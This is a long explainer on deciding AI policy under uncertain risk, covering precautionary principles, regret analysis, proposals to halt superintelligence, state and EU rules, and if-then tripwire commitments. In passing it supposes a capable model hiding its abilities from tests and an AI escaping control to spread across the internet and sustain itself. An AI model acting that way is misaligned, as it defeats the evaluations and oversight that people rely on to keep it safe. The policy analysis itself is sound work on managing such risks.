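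The regulator could do something similar with its safeguard. Suppose it pays in two instalments of 5 units and gets no protection until it has paid both. Carla's range permits it to start. A year later the range also permits it to stop, because finishing breaks even at 1%, which is within the range. If it stops, it has spent 5 units and has no protection, which is worse than never starting, whatever the probability.

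Some philosophers have proposed rules that forbid refusing both of Elga's bets, and Elga has conceded that such rules exist. Others reply that refusing both is permissible and that the stricter rules give odd advice in other cases. A regulator's simplest remedy is to choose a whole plan at the outset and stick to it unless something relevant changes. This is harder for a government than for one person, because a government may lose the next election.

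Ranges are also harder to grade than single credences. No rule that scores a range with a single number can be strictly proper, so the organisers of a forecasting tournament can't reward Carla for honesty the way they can reward Ben. She could make her range so wide that it was never wrong.

### Resilience and policies without regret

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for policies that do some good whatever the risk. Their approach centres on resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope better with shocks later.

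They describe three groups of policies as "no regret". One protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Another builds expertise in government and makes developers disclose more. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and requirements to report accidents. Carla could recommend most of these without narrowing her range.

In a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give resilience an even larger role, calling it the most neglected defence against AI risks and writing that it "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, so one can support resilience without believing that AI progress is about to stall. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*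 admits that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience.

These policies are "no regret" only compared with doing nothing. Monitoring leaves the regulator at most 0.1 units worse off than doing nothing at any probability in Carla's range. But if the chance of the accident is 20%, a regulator that chose monitoring alone would be 70.2 units worse off than one that bought the safeguard. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* made much the same point by asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Resilience easily passes that test as an addition to stronger measures, but anyone who uses it as a reason to reject those measures needs an argument that the risk is low or that the measures would backfire.

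Other researchers would rather try to estimate the missing probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that AI poses a harder problem than Knight's, because nobody can even list the disasters that would need probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and wind direction.

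Repeating the process would identify disasters that nobody had imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since people would have to turn a vague dread into a specific scenario that somebody can price. But underwriters can price a car bomb because they know what buildings cost and how explosives behave. They have much less evidence about superintelligence, and their estimates might differ as widely as those of other forecasters. Robust decision making has a related weakness, because a computer can test a policy only in futures that somebody has thought to include.

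### The dispute over a pause

A pause is a hard case for policies meant to work whatever the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise is unlikely to work here, because some defences against one kind of future make the other kind more dangerous. Releasing powerful models openly might spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but it might also put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. Limiting who can build such models has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that such limits would require unprecedented international cooperation, concentrate the market and leave many products exposed to the same flaw.

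A pause that applied to everyone wouldn't favour one company over another, but enforcing it would still require somebody to control who builds what. Suppose one side believes that the chance of an AI accident is 30% and that a pause is harmless apart from its price. The other believes that the chance is 0.1% and that a pause would add a 5% chance of some equally bad disaster. With the costs and effects from the regulator's menu, their regrets are:

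| Option | Regret if the first side is right | Regret if the second side is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Monitoring | 150.2 | 0.1 | 150.2 |
| Safeguard | 40 | 9.5 | 40 |
| Pause | 0 | 139.1 | 139.1 |

The regulator can recommend the safeguard as a compromise without deciding who is right, but each side can change the answer by changing an estimate that nobody can check. The recommendation depends on the safeguard removing half of the risk. People who want a pause would probably deny that it does, and they might say that no existing safeguard would do much against a superintelligence. If it removed only a tenth of the risk they fear, its largest regret would rise to 160, and the pause's largest regret would be the smallest of the options. If the second side then said that a pause would add a 10% chance of disaster instead of 5%, monitoring's would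 be the smallest.

Preparing for a pause may be more widely acceptable than starting one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be better prepared to change course. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning. The employees and these researchers could all support better measurement and accept a plan to change course at a signal agreed in advance.

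They would have more trouble agreeing on the tools. Anything capable of halting AI development worldwide would give whoever controlled it a great deal of power, which is one of the dangers Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid. Someone who thinks superintelligence is two years away will also see every month of preparation as risky, while someone who expects it in thirty years will see little harm in waiting.

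## Precautionary principles as thresholds of harm and evidence

Environmental regulators have long had to make decisions without an agreed probability of harm. Many governments adopted a precautionary principle, which allows or requires them to act against a threat before scientists have proved that it is real. Past failures were one reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how regulators often disregarded dangers such as asbestos because nobody had proved the link to disease, and by the time somebody did, it was too late to prevent severe damage.

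The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes them as a damage condition, which specifies the harm an activity might cause; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm; and a remedy. Together they form an action threshold, since the principle calls for the remedy if the possible harm is bad enough and the evidence for it is good enough.

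### From Rio to prohibition

The two best-known versions of the precautionary principle come from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 and a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. The legal scholar Richard Stewart has described a stricter, "prohibitory" version.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | There is a threat, but scientists lack full certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
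| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | There is a threat, even if some causes and effects are not fully established | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| Prohibitory | Substantial harm | The activity has an uncertain potential for harm, and its supporters haven't shown that the risk is negligible | Prohibit the activity |

Turner and Hartzell point out that people can comply with the Rio version while taking no precautions, provided they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. Ann could therefore go on opposing the regulator's safeguard, because her reason is that it costs more than it saves at a credence of 0.5%. Under the prohibitory version, a developer would have to show that its system presented no appreciable risk. If 0.1% counts as appreciable, the developer couldn't persuade even Ann, because her credence is higher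 than that.

None of these versions includes a probability. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the regulator keeps its 2% threshold and relies on Carla, who puts the chance of an accident between 0.1% and 20%. Her range doesn't show whether the risk is above or below 2%. The regulator therefore can't justify requiring the safeguard if it has to show that the risk is above 2%, but it can if the developer has to show that the risk is below 2%.

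Developers who bear the burden of proof only have to meet some standard, not prove absolute safety. They also have a reason to investigate the risk, whereas under a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" they may prefer not to find out. But the standard can be too hard to meet. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an accident is below 2%, a developer would need 149 comparable systems to run without an accident.

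A knowledge condition is a threshold on evidence, and the strength of the evidence for a threat doesn't determine how probable the harm is. The threat of an asteroid strike would pass almost any test of evidence, although a devastating strike is very unlikely in any given century. Extinction caused by AI would fail a test that required precedents, even if the regulator applying the test thought extinction fairly likely.

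### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's, as sensible. He objects to strong versions, which require governments to regulate any risk to health, safety or the environment that has some minimal scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and no matter how high the cost. He argues that strong versions give no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, creates such a risk.

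Precautions can also cause harm. Long drug trials, for example, protect patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When the US government considered stricter limits on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close local water systems and leave people using private wells with more arsenic.

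A pause in AI development has the same problem. A strong precautionary principle requires the pause because advanced AI could plausibly kill everyone, but it also forbids the pause because the delay could plausibly hold back treatments that could save millions of people. The principle would forbid even the regulator's modest safeguard if it might delay a system that designs medicines.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice losses more than missed gains and tend to assume that nature is benign. If an AI system designed a drug that killed somebody, newspapers would report it, but they could not name a patient who would have lived if someone had already built a system that found a cure.

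Defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are rarely equal. This answers Sunstein's objection in many environmental cases. But requiring more evidence before the principle applies doesn't solve the problem by itself, as the philosopher Daniel Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. If the precaution's own dangers also meet the higher standard, the principle again recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

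### Gardiner's four conditions

Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) limits the principle to cases where it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Gardiner takes the conditions for such cases from the philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have realistic outcomes that they cannot accept. Buying fire insurance is an everyday example, since a household pays a small premium to avoid ruin.

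The regulator's safeguard looks similar, with a price of 10 units against a loss of 1,000, and Carla has no reliable probability, but the safeguard only halves the chance of the accident. The worst outcome of buying it is that the accident happens anyway, for a total loss of 1,010 units, so a regulator who compared only worst outcomes would not buy it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a parallel case in which a chemical might save a dying lake but would harm animals that drink from it, and the lake might die anyway. He concludes that the precautionary choice is to leave the lake alone. Most AI safety measures reduce risk without eliminating it, so Gardiner's principle offers them little support.

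A pause also fails to guarantee an acceptable minimum if it could lead to a war or let a less careful country build the dangerous system. Even a pause without these dangers might fail the condition about gains. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure cares a great deal about doing better than the minimum, but someone who thinks no number of cures could compensate for extinction would say the condition is met. Gardiner expects such disputes. He thinks the argument over climate change is about whether his conditions hold, not about the principle.

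Steel objects that when all the conditions hold, the decision is easy and many other rules give the same advice. The principle then gives little guidance in the difficult cases, where precaution is expensive or only partly effective. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead bases caution on giving worse outcomes extra weight, even when the probabilities are precise. Ben could then be cautious with his definite 5%, but he would still have to decide how much extra weight to give.

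### Proportionality and consistency

Steel keeps the principle's three parts but requires them to fit together. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. A regulator first sets a safety target and treats missing it as the harm, then uses the weakest knowledge condition that doesn't produce contradictory advice.

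Suppose the regulator wants to prevent any loss of 1,000 units that experts can plausibly explain. The safeguard passes this test as long as nobody can explain how buying it might cause a loss that large. The pause fails because experts can explain how it might let a less careful country take the lead and cause an equally bad accident. To recommend the pause consistently, the regulator would have to demand stronger evidence, such as failures in tests of real systems, and the AI accident would have to meet that standard while the danger from the pause didn't. If neither met it, the regulator would no longer have a reason to act.

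This improves on the strong principle because it gives the regulator something definite to compare, but it favours untried remedies. For example, there has never been a worldwide pause in AI development, so evidence about the dangers of a pause will be thin whether they are large or small.

Whether delayed medicine counts against a pause depends on the damage condition. If only extinction counts as harm, no number of deaths from disease can make the pause inconsistent with the principle. If a million deaths is enough, a fairly short delay might meet the condition. If AI could have prevented 1% of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, a pause would lead to a million additional deaths in less than 20 months. A reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* complains in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that Steel never defines "catastrophic". Steel applies the word to climate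 change but not to a carbon tax that would reduce world output by 1–3.5%, and the reviewer sees no stated basis for comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one.

The reviewer also worries about counting the same harm more than once, because Steel wants both scientists and regulators to be cautious. Suppose an evaluator doubles every risk estimate to be safe, and the regulator halves its threshold from 2% to 1% for the same reason. The regulator will then require the safeguard at a true risk of 0.5%, a quarter of the 2% at which it is worth buying.

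Steel's best argument for precaution is historical. He examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had done something mild and easily reversed, such as putting a warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers had frequently caused serious and lasting harm. This is good evidence that governments tend to act too late, but weaker evidence for a global halt to AI development, which would cost far more than a label and be much harder to reverse.

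### Three proposals for AI

In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people soon signed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then described how governments could enforce one. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for regulating AI models more like aircraft, and Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework to go with his essay.

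| Proposal | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction | None needed to start; lifting the ban requires scientific consensus on safety and public support | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Halt agreement | Mainly extinction | Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10% | Ban the largest training runs, restrict research and monitor chips |
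| Anthropic's framework | Catastrophe involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research | An assessment finds a significant risk despite safeguards, or the testing was missing or inadequate | Fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |

The superintelligence statement puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, who would need "broad scientific consensus" that they could do so safely and keep the system under control, as well as "strong" support from the public. The statement doesn't define "broad" or "strong", so people could disagree about whether the conditions had been met. Public support isn't evidence of safety, and voters could refuse a system that every scientist considered safe. Their refusal would make sense if they object partly because companies are imposing a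 risk on people who never agreed to it. People with very different credences could sign the statement, as with *Pacing the Frontier*.

Scher and colleagues argue from a probability. They write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Their threshold is therefore below 10%, but this doesn't show whether they would still want a halt at 1%. A less burdensome safeguard would raise the threshold for a halt, but they believe that no lesser measure would be adequate.

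The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit, so developers could no longer train models on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that racing to build superintelligence creates more risk. That is the right kind of answer to Sunstein, though it relies on comparing risks, not just on precaution.

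Amodei's analogy with aviation suggests a similar burden of proof. An airliner can't carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe, so inconclusive tests keep it on the ground. Amodei wants governments to block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". But Anthropic's framework is more permissive in one respect. One of its suggested protections against overreach would let the agency act only on listed violations, and not on its own assessment of the risk. If a competent evaluator with enough time and access ended up as unsure as Carla, there would be no listed violation, and the model could stay on the market.

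Amodei also wants drug regulators to move faster. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he fears that AI will produce far more candidate drugs than regulators can handle. Shortening that process would reduce one of the harms of delay that Sunstein describes, without weakening the tests on AI models.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. That accusation is less convincing when applied to small rivals, because the framework would exempt any developer that both earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research.

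Governments can intervene without stating a threshold, but then developers can't tell when to expect it. That same month, US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models after Amazon reported a way around one model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The company then took both offline entirely because of export controls. Critics complained that the government was regulating by emergency intervention instead of through a clear process. By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

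### Laws that let developers set the threshold

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose such a risk and what they will do about it. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the law leaves developers to decide how much evidence of danger should prevent a release.

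The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. They must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, justify that choice, and not proceed with a model that exceeds it. The code therefore includes a requirement to stop that SB 53 lacks, but companies still set the threshold that triggers it.

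There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. Amodei says that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, unimportant items could take up most of the effort while the lists missed some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own rules much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. But companies can choose standards their models are likely to meet, and outsiders have no common standard to hold them to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that most thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks came from companies' own frameworks and typically weren't based on specific threats, while governments' thresholds were vague. The company Magic, for example, set a threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new security flaws, while Nvidia acknowledged the risk but set no threshold.

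### Ranking precautions and excluding fanciful harms

Once a threat meets a precautionary principle's conditions, the principle gives little help in choosing between remedies. If the regulator wants to remove at least half of the risk, Steel's efficiency requirement leads it to choose the safeguard, which meets the target and costs less than the pause. The choice is the same whether the chance of an accident is 1% or 30%. But at 1%, monitoring has a lower total expected cost than the safeguard (9.2 units compared with 15), and at 30% the pause does (120 compared with 160). The regulator needs a credence to see that the target is too strict at 1% and too lax at 30%.

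Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Regulators can use this to decide the order in which to act, but not whether a particular control is worth its cost.

Regulators also have to decide which threats to take seriously. Manson compares a principle that applies to any possible catastrophe with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for that reason, and any precaution might likewise cause a catastrophe of its own. Regulators therefore need a minimum standard of plausibility. Turner and Hartzell note that if they set it too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain threats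 it was meant to address.

The philosopher David Resnik thinks plausibility needn't involve probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would judge a threat by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power, and might accept it as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was plausible in this sense, because physicists could describe how it might happen and had to do calculations to rule it out.

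These criteria can exclude Pascal's wager, but they can't exclude a coherent and detailed story that is extremely unlikely. Adding detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. The break-even probability, below which a regulator can ignore a threat, also depends on the stakes. When the possible loss is enormous, this probability is tiny, and a regulator could easily call a threat "plausible" whether its chance was above or below it.

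## Observable triggers and if-then commitments

A precautionary principle calls for action once the evidence of a threat is good enough. After the evidence arrives, people tend to argue about what counts as good enough. With a trigger, they settle this before anyone runs the test.

In AI policy, most triggers are part of if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

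### A commitment about weapons

In the Carnegie Endowment primer's detailed example, the "tripwire capability" that triggers the commitment is a model's ability to coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and the coaching has to give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. That probability is only the chance that an attempt succeeds, so people can accept the definition without agreeing on how many amateurs will try or when a model will be able to help them.

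Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the test would involve releasing the weapon. Testers can come close by giving novices laboratory tasks that are about as difficult but use a harmless substitute. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such test, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with or without the model, and testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. These experiments are slow and expensive, so developers mostly ask models questions about chemistry and biology.

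A model that fails these simple tests is unlikely to be a good coach, but a model could answer every question and still coach badly. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) therefore suggests preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. One such test would have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should act as if the danger were real.

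Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, since better prompts or extra tools may bring out abilities the testers missed. A commitment can therefore include a safety buffer, so that it takes effect when tests suggest the capability is near. The developer must then make sure that determined users can't get the dangerous advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

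Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers whose safeguards take a lot of preparation, because developers can adopt cheap and quick safeguards as soon as a danger seems plausible. The danger must also be very large, such as a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion. His six candidate tripwires are all AI capabilities, with two related to chemical and biological weapons, two to cyberattacks, one to mass persuasion and one to automating AI research.

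Ideally, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. By the same break-even test as before, a safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is worthwhile if a model with the capability would otherwise have more than a 2% chance of causing one. Whoever chooses a tripwire has to make this judgement, at least roughly. It is easier than estimating p(doom) because it doesn't require predicting whether or when such a model will exist.

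### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The weapons tripwire is a capability threshold, because it depends on what a model can do. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

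A risk threshold concerns what people care about, but applying one requires an estimate of the risk, and for AI those estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit without further safeguards, and base their decisions mainly on those capabilities. They found that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. Capability thresholds are the most common type in companies' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

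Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can lead to different decisions. Suppose the regulator accepts at most a 2% chance of an accident from any one model, and its analysts think a model that can coach an amateur to make the weapon has a 10% chance of causing one. A capability threshold that requires only the regulator's usual safeguard would allow the model's release once the safeguard was in place. But the safeguard only halves the risk, to 5%, so a risk threshold of 2% would still forbid the release. If governments then made the weapon's ingredients so hard to buy that the risk without the safeguard fell to 1%, the capability threshold would still require the safeguard, but the risk threshold would not.

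A risk threshold also has to specify which risks it covers. If a company accepts a 2% chance of disaster from each of four independent dangers, it accepts a nearly 8% chance in total. US rocket launch regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total.

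Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can both keep a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing its results. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk, which outsiders can't easily check. Capability tests leave less room for this, though people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

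### Lead time on the Thames

Flood planners have more experience than AI developers with tying expensive measures to future observations. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, covers London's flood defences for the rest of the century. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, so the planners mapped out several sequences of measures, known as adaptive pathways. One might involve improving the existing walls and the Thames Barrier for decades, while another might lead to a new barrier downstream.

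Planners who use this method monitor signposts, which are quantities such as the sea level or the condition of the defences. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which they have to start the next measure. The trigger must be reached well before the old defences become inadequate, because a barrier takes decades to design and build. When the Environment Agency updated the plan in 2023, it aimed to choose the estuary's long-term defences by 2040 so that they could be working by 2070.

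The right trigger depends on how fast the indicator is changing. Suppose existing sea defences can cope with a rise of 100 centimetres and replacing them takes 30 years. If the sea rises by half a centimetre a year, it will rise another 15 centimetres during construction, so work has to start when the rise reaches 85 centimetres. If it rises by 1.5 centimetres a year, work has to start at 55 centimetres. The gap between the trigger and the limit is the lead time multiplied by the rate of change.

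The safety buffer in an if-then commitment has the same purpose, but AI progress can speed up much more suddenly than sea level rise. One measure of progress is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's results from testing its models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A buffer of 0.02 would have given OpenAI about 11 months to prepare at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one.

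A single measure can exaggerate a change of pace, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* had already reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures in April 2026. A buffer based on past progress is therefore likely to be too small. Developers can reduce the problem by shortening the lead time. The Thames planners protect riverside land from development to leave room for later defences, and AI companies can similarly build up their security before any model needs it.

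### Who should agree to wait

The Carnegie Endowment primer presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and people who think they are far off or will never come. The first group expects the commitments to require strong safeguards soon, while the second expects them to require little more than testing. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, calls the approach "worldview-agnostic".

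Suppose the regulator can buy its safeguard now, never buy it, or buy it only if a test flags a danger. Like the study the regulator considered commissioning, the test flags 80% of cases in which an accident is coming and 10% of those in which it isn't. The safeguard breaks even when the probability of an accident is 2%. Suppose also, for now, that waiting for the result costs nothing and that no accident can happen in the meantime.

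The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The break-even odds are 2/98, or 1/49. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies a person's odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8. A clear result multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9.

Someone should buy the safeguard after a flag only if the flag raises their odds above 1/49. Their odds must therefore start above 1/392, a credence of about 0.25%. Anyone who starts below this would refuse the safeguard whatever the test showed.

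A clear result should persuade someone not to buy the safeguard only if it brings their odds below 1/49. For that to happen, their odds must start below 9/98, a credence of about 8.4%. Anyone with a higher credence would want the safeguard even after a clear result, so they have no reason to wait for the result.

Everyone who puts the risk between 0.25% and 8.4% should accept "act only if flagged", including Ann, at 0.5%, and Ben, at 5%. Ann and Ben would still disagree about the risk after either result but would agree on what to do.

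For any test that flags a share s of dangerous cases and a smaller share f of safe ones, and for break-even odds of o*, the people who should agree to wait have odds between

o* × f/s and o* × (1 − f)/(1 − s).

With the regulator's test, the upper odds are 36 times the lower odds, a range wide enough to cover serious disagreements. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. If the stakes and the test were like the regulator's, both should sign the commitment. But a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, which is high enough that they should act without waiting for a flag, and some superforecasters were so close to zero that a flag shouldn't move them to act. It is therefore too strong to call if-then commitments "worldview-agnostic".

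Signers also have to agree on how good the test is. If Ben thinks it catches only 40% of dangerous cases, perhaps because a capable model might hide its abilities, the limits become 0.5% and 3%, and he should want the safeguard now. People who worry most about superintelligence often doubt tests in this way, so their views on the test and the risk may together keep them from signing.

The safety buffer also affects who signs. Suppose the regulator makes the test more sensitive, so that it flags 95% of dangerous cases but also 30% of safe ones. The limits rise to 0.64% and 22%. Someone with a credence of 20% can now accept waiting, because a clear result is much more reassuring. Ann no longer can, because a flag would raise her credence only to about 1.6%. People negotiating over the size of a buffer are therefore still partly arguing about the probability.

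### When waiting is costly

Waiting is rarely free. Some of the risk may fall before the result arrives and the safeguard is working. Call this share d, and let p be a person's credence in the accident. Buying the safeguard now has a total expected cost of 10 + 500p units, as before. If waiting is free, the total expected cost of buying only after a flag is 1 + 607p, which includes the price of false alarms and the losses from dangers that the test misses. If a share d of the risk comes too early, waiting costs a further 400dp, because the safeguard can't reduce that part. The two options are equally good when

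p = 9/(107 + 400d).

The lower limit rises as well, to 1/(393 − 400d), since a safeguard that arrives late is worth less.

| Share of the risk that comes too early | Never act below | Act now above | Who should agree to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 8.4% | Ann and Ben |
| 10% | 0.28% | 6.1% | Ann and Ben |
| 25% | 0.34% | 4.3% | Ann |
| 50% | 0.52% | 2.9% | Neither |

If more than about 86% of the risk comes too early, nobody should wait, whatever their credence. A direct charge for testing also narrows the range of credences at which people should wait. If the test costs 2 units and waiting is otherwise free, that range is 0.76% to 6.5%, which excludes Ann.

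These limits describe what each person would choose if the decision were theirs alone, but in politics people often sign agreements they consider second best. Suppose waiting adds no loss of its own. Someone with a credence of 20% then expects a loss of 110 units from acting now, about 122 from waiting for the test and 200 from never acting. If governments refuse to act now, that person should gladly support the commitment. Someone with a credence of 0.1% expects a loss of 1 unit from never acting, 1.6 from waiting and 10.5 from acting now, so they might also sign if the alternative is acting now.

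Carla's range of 0.1% to 20% puts her in both positions. Levi's rule permits her to sign, because waiting is the best option for part of her range. If she minimized her largest regret, she would narrowly favor buying now, because her largest regret would be 9.5 units from buying now and about 12.4 from waiting.

This makes the commitment a better compromise than one would expect from the limits alone, but it also means some signers would prefer a different policy and may keep pressing for it after they sign. The agreement lasts only as long as neither side is strong enough to override the other.

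### Signs that arrive with the harm

If-then commitments assume that a test can reveal the danger before an accident, which depends on the trigger people choose. For example, a government could promise to regulate AI's role in biology once somebody had killed people with a weapon that they could not have made without AI. Such a promise would win support easily because it would require nothing of anyone until the danger was beyond doubt. But the first such attack might kill millions. The first AI system to improve itself rapidly outside anyone's control, or to spread across the internet and sustain itself there, might also do more damage than a government could repair.

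For such harms, d could be close to 1 if the trigger is the harm itself. A proactive trigger is an earlier sign, such as a controlled experiment in which novices succeed only with the model's help, or a test showing that a model has most of the skills it would need to survive on its own. The government's first response could be modest, such as paying for a larger and more realistic study before restricting anything.

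Proactive triggers cost money before there is any proof of danger, and they sometimes give false alarms. If a test has a 10% false alarm rate and its errors are independent, a regulator who uses it on seven safe models has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm. Testing is still far cheaper than restricting every model in case one is dangerous, so someone who thinks danger is fairly unlikely can support it.

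Waiting for harm is sensible when the first incidents are small. In Karnofsky's example, early cases of fraud might lead banks to improve their defences before losses became very large. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that some AI risks build up through many small incidents and may be too hard to anticipate, so governments might do better to notice and respond to them than to commit in advance. If-then commitments are most useful for sudden disasters that have a detectable precursor, and nobody yet knows whether loss of control to a superintelligence would have one.

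The response must also still be possible when the sign appears. Transformer warns that legislators may be too late if they wait until a model crosses a tripwire and then take another 24 months to pass a law. It recommends requiring companies to adopt and follow commitments now, but leaving the details to guidance because little is known about which capabilities to look for. This shortens the delay, since only the details would remain to be settled when the sign appeared.

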